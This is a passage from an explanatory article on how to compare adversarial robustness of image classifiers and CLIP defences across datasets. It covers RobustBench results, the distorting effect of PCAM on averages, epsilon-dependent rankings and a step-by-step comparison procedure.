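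Changing the labels can affect both discriminability and the distance between classes. Konz and Mazurowski trained networks on one collection of brain scans to detect either any bleeding or one specific type. Detecting the specific type was easier, with accuracy of 80–85% rather than 73–76%. In that task, the closest images with different labels were also further apart, giving a lower label sharpness (1.45 × 10⁻⁴ rather than 2.1 × 10⁻⁴).

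But greater discriminability doesn't always bring greater robustness. Mouton and colleagues perturbed medical training images until a network gave a randomly chosen wrong answer, then relabelled the images with that answer. To a person, the images looked unchanged but mislabelled. A new network trained only on these images had 59% balanced accuracy on unperturbed, correctly labelled test images of tissue, where chance was 11%. It must have learned from patterns that predict the class but that a tiny perturbation can change.

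These fragile patterns make the classes easier to tell apart. On the tissue images, a network that could use them had 88.6% clean accuracy, compared with 76.1% for one trained to resist attack. Under attack, the first network misclassified almost every image.

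## How should robustness be compared across datasets?

RobustBench ranks models separately for each dataset, but readers can still put its top results side by side. The table shows the most robust model under L∞ attacks on each of three datasets. The ImageNet row comes from *VanillaBench*, which reports that the newest model in these rankings dates from 2024.

| Dataset | Classes | ε | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
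|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The ImageNet model scores much higher under attack than the CIFAR-100 model, despite having ten times as many classes to choose from, but the ImageNet attack can change each pixel value only half as much. Accuracy can't rise as ε grows, so the ImageNet model would score at most 62% at 8/255, and the CIFAR-100 model would score at least about 43% at 4/255. These bounds don't show which model is more accurate at equal ε. However, the CIFAR-10 model is more accurate than the ImageNet model at both values of ε, because it would score at least about 74% at 4/255 and the ImageNet model would score at most 62% at 8/255.

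The leading models also differ in architecture, which strongly affects robustness. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four robust ImageNet networks tested on the same 1,000 images at 4/255. Accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 42.2% for a ResNet-101 to 62.3% for Swin-L, a much larger Transformer. That 20-point range is as wide as the gap between ImageNet and CIFAR-100 in the table.

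The attacks also differ in strength. MeanSparse, a defence added to a network after training, scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, which would put it first. An attack adapted to the defence reduced this to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench reports a similar drop, from 44.78% to 42.25%. The leading ImageNet model also uses MeanSparse, but its 62.12% comes from AutoAttack alone and may be a few points too high.

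One training recipe appears in both CIFAR rankings, which allows a fairer comparison. Wang and colleagues trained a WideResNet-70-16 on each dataset with 50 million extra synthetic images. Attacks at ε = 8/255 reduce accuracy from 93.25% to 70.69% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.22% to 42.66% on CIFAR-100.

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Smaller loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points lost | 22.6 | 32.6 | CIFAR-10 |
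| Share of clean accuracy kept | 75.8% | 56.7% | CIFAR-10 |
| Share kept after correcting for chance | 72.9% | 56.1% | CIFAR-10 |
| Loss in log-odds | 1.75 | 1.41 | CIFAR-100 |
| Loss in standard deviations | 0.95 | 0.87 | CIFAR-100 |

The last row converts accuracies into distances, as in the example of two overlapping classes. These figures support the claim that the CIFAR-10 network is right more often under attack, but whether it resists attack better depends on the scale.

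### Averages over many datasets

Vision-language models make it easy to test one network on many datasets. The best known, CLIP, learned from 400 million image-text pairs to match images with descriptions. It classifies an image by comparing it with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and picking the closest match. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no training on the new dataset.

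Papers on defending CLIP often summarise their results in one average across datasets. *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) and *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025) both average over 15 datasets. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports average gains of about 12% at ε = 2/255 and 6.5% at 4/255. Such averages can include both ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and PCAM, which has two. PCAM consists of microscope images of lymph-node tissue, about half of which contain tumour.

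*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) tests several defences on 16 datasets under PGD at ε = 1/255. One defence, TeCoA, trains CLIP's image encoder on attacked images. Its accuracy on PCAM is 49.96% without an attack and 48.24% with one, so it does no better than a coin flip on clean images, and the attack changes almost none of its right answers. A model that nearly always gave the same answer would score like this, though we would need to count TeCoA's answers to confirm that it does so. Yet PCAM is TeCoA's third-best result under attack and contributes 3.0 points to its 26.5% average.

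Scores like these can decide which defence looks better. Hedge Defense and Anti-adversary both adjust each image before CLIP classifies it. In the tests by Xing and colleagues, Hedge Defense has the higher average, but only because it scores 44.7% on PCAM, where Anti-adversary scores 5.0%. *AGFT* (Cui, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of training CLIP on attacked images, using 15 datasets. Under attack, all of these training methods score below 40% on PCAM, where giving the same answer for every image would score 50%. The table shows how the averages change when PCAM is left out.

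| Defences compared | Average with PCAM | Average without PCAM |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge Defense, Anti-adversary | 13.8%, 12.0% | 11.7%, 12.5% |
| GLADIATOR, PMG-AFT | 43.5%, 41.7% | 43.8%, 43.3% |
| AGFT, GLADIATOR | 46.6%, 43.5% | 47.5%, 43.8% |

The first ranking reverses, and the second lead shrinks by almost three-quarters. AGFT's lead grows slightly, so PCAM doesn't explain it.

A classifier that ignores the image would average about 5.7% accuracy over the 16 datasets of Xing and colleagues, if the classes in each are equally common. More than half of that comes from PCAM. Undefended CLIP averages only 2.7% at ε = 1/255. At 4/255, Hedge Defense averages 1.2% and TeCoA, trained at 1/255, averages 6.5%. TeCoA's average is only about 0.8 percentage points above that of a classifier that ignores the image, so it may not reflect real robustness.

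### Fine-tuning on simple and complex datasets

Comparing methods on several datasets can also lead to claims about the datasets. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Vision Transformer, pretrained on 14 million images, on five datasets using seven methods. These ranged from updating every weight to updating only a few, as BitFit does. Li and colleagues attacked the networks repeatedly during fine-tuning, using PGD at ε = 1/255.

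Li and colleagues scored each method by the area under its Pareto frontier, the curve through the stages of training that no other stage beats on both clean and robust accuracy. BitFit's area was more than 75% above the average for all methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Compacter, which adds small trainable modules, was 57.5% above average on Caltech-256, a set of everyday objects, and 34.6% above average on CUB-200, a set of birds. They conclude that BitFit suits simple tasks and Compacter suits complex ones.

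The percentages compare methods on the same dataset, so the number of classes can't favour any method. But the conclusion about complexity rests on comparing datasets, which differ in other ways, such as image size. CIFAR images are 32 pixels across, while the network takes images 224 pixels across. The percentages also depend on the average area. A lead of 0.05 is 50% of an average area of 0.1, but only 10% of an average area of 0.5.

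Comparisons also depend on when training stops. On Caltech-256, robust accuracy peaked at about 25% after 400 steps for several methods and then fell to about 10%, while clean accuracy climbed to about 90%. A comparison of fully trained networks would miss most of the robustness they had earlier.

Li and colleagues also offer a calculation that links robustness to the task. A linear classifier adds up d weak features, each with standard deviation 1 and a mean of +η for one class and −η for the other. Fine-tuning doubles the weights of k features. They derive that 99% clean accuracy requires

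η ≥ 2.33 / √(k + d)

and conclude that updating every weight lets a network rely on weaker, more fragile features. This is a mistake. Doubling every weight doubles the total but never changes its sign, so the classifier gives the same answers and still needs η ≥ 2.33/√d. The formula counts a doubled feature as two independent ones.

However, the number of features, d, still affects robustness. With fewer features, each must be stronger for a classifier to reach 99% accuracy, so an attack has to move each one further.

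### When the curves cross

Risse and colleagues show how much a ranking can depend on the choice of ε. They tested four CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture, each trained with a different method for resisting attacks. The table lists the networks' robust accuracy.

| ε | Adversarial training | Robust loss | Margin + adversarial training | Margin for several norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 62% | 57% | 58% | 46% |
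| 4/255 | 32% | 43% | 37% | 26% |
| 8/255 | 8% | 27% | 16% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at ε = 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. All three values are common in the literature, so a paper could report any of these rankings while following normal practice. Risse and colleagues also prove that for any two separate sets of ε values, one can construct data and two classifiers so that one classifier is better throughout the first set and the other is better throughout the second. Testing a few more values therefore can't rule out a reversal at values that weren't tested.

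Risse and colleagues surveyed 22 robustness papers from three conferences in 2019 and 2020, and found that 12 gave results for a single perturbation size ε and only five examined a wide range. Testing at a single ε also favors networks that are only just robust at that value. Some accuracy curves for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST change slope near the ε used in training, which Risse and colleagues suggest may be a sign of overfitting to that size.

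### A procedure for comparing datasets

The following steps deal with these problems in order. They also apply to averages over datasets.

1. Fix the question before looking at results, because it determines whether to use raw accuracy or control for difficulty. This step costs nothing.

2. Match the number of classes and the clean accuracy, or report both. Reporting them is free. Matching them means training extra networks, and merging or dropping classes changes the task.

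3. Scale ε to the distances between classes in each dataset, or show results at several scales. Measuring the distances among 10,000 images takes about 50 million comparisons, but no training.

4. Include a classifier that ignores its input. Its accuracy at every ε is the share of the commonest class, so this takes one line of code.

5. Use a strong attack, and adapt it to any defence. FGSM computes one gradient per image, while two attacks of 100 steps each compute 200. Adapting an attack also takes an expert's time.

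6. Report the raw curves and at least two corrected scores with different weaknesses. Ten values of ε cost ten times as much as one, unless the attack searches for the smallest perturbation that works, which gives the whole curve. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports the median of these smallest perturbations. If misclassified images count as zero, the median is the ε at which accuracy falls to 50%, so rescaling accuracy doesn't affect it. It is zero for any model with clean accuracy below 50%.

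7. Repeat the training with several random seeds. This is usually the most expensive step, because 20 seeds mean 20 times as much training. The fine-tuning study already needed 231 models and 12 data-centre graphics processors. Extra seeds also don't replace extra datasets.

8. Claim a difference only if it has the same direction on every reasonable scale. The cost is that many comparisons will end without a winner.

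### Applying the procedure to two defences of CLIP

*Robust CLIP* (2024) introduced FARE, which trains CLIP's image encoder on attacked images without using their labels. It compares FARE with TeCoA, which does use labels, on 13 datasets that neither was trained on. These are the averages for the versions trained at ε = 4/255:

| | FARE | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 61.1% | 54.2% |
| Robust accuracy, ε = 2/255 | 45.9% | 42.3% |
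| Robust accuracy, ε = 4/255 | 32.4% | 31.9% |

The paper concludes that FARE is the most robust on average at both sizes, though only slightly at 4/255. The attacks are fairly strong, since they are the first two from AutoAttack with 100 steps each. But the datasets again include PCAM, where FARE scores 50.0% without an attack and 50.2% at both attack sizes. (An attack can't raise accuracy, so the two figures probably come from different samples of images.) FARE keeps 100% of its clean accuracy on PCAM, so ranking the datasets by that share would make FARE appear most robust on PCAM.

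FARE's lead over TeCoA at 4/255 isn't reliable, because it depends on whether PCAM is included and how scores are corrected for chance. Without PCAM, the lead falls from 0.5 points to 0.06. With PCAM included, correcting each dataset for chance raises the lead to 1.0, because the correction doubles differences on two-class datasets such as PCAM, where TeCoA scores only 44.0%. If scores below chance are then counted as zero, TeCoA leads by 0.2.

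FARE's lead at 2/255 stays between 3.4 and 3.7 points under all of these treatments. On this evidence, FARE is the better choice for someone who expects attacks of that size.

FARE is more accurate than TeCoA under attack because it starts from a higher clean accuracy. Its lead is 6.9 points on clean images but only half that at 2/255, since its average falls by 15.3 points and TeCoA's by 11.9. TeCoA also keeps a larger share of its clean accuracy (78% against 75%) and loses less in log-odds. The comparison has one trained model per method, so it is unclear how much these differences would vary between training runs.

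### Ranking models only within one dataset

Researchers can avoid many of these difficulties by comparing models only on the same dataset, where a constant answer gets the same score whichever model gives it. They can combine results from several datasets by counting how many each model wins instead of averaging accuracies. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists seven models' results on nine datasets, each with more than two classes, which allows such a count.

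Leaving out PCAM, FARE beats TeCoA on 10 of 12 datasets at 2/255 and on 7 of 12 at 4/255. If each dataset were a coin flip, a given model would win at least 10 about 2% of the time and at least 7 about 39% of the time. These percentages are rough because the datasets aren't independent (two are versions of ImageNet), but they lead to the same conclusions as the procedure and take almost no effort to calculate.

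Ranking models within a dataset can't show whether medical scans are easier to attack than photographs. But a hospital choosing between two networks for its own scans doesn't need to know that, and neither does someone developing a defence for one kind of image.

Rankings within a dataset can also depend on which images are in the test set. Pestana and colleagues compared BaRT, the defence that randomly alters images, with ResUpNet, which uses a second network to clean them. They protected a ResNet-50 with each and attacked it using PGD at ε = 0.01. ResUpNet had higher accuracy on non-robust images (28.0% to BaRT's 5.9%), but BaRT had higher accuracy on robust images (93.9% to 86.0%). The undefended network already had 99.8% accuracy on the robust images, so both defences lowered accuracy there, and BaRT ranked first only because it lowered it less.
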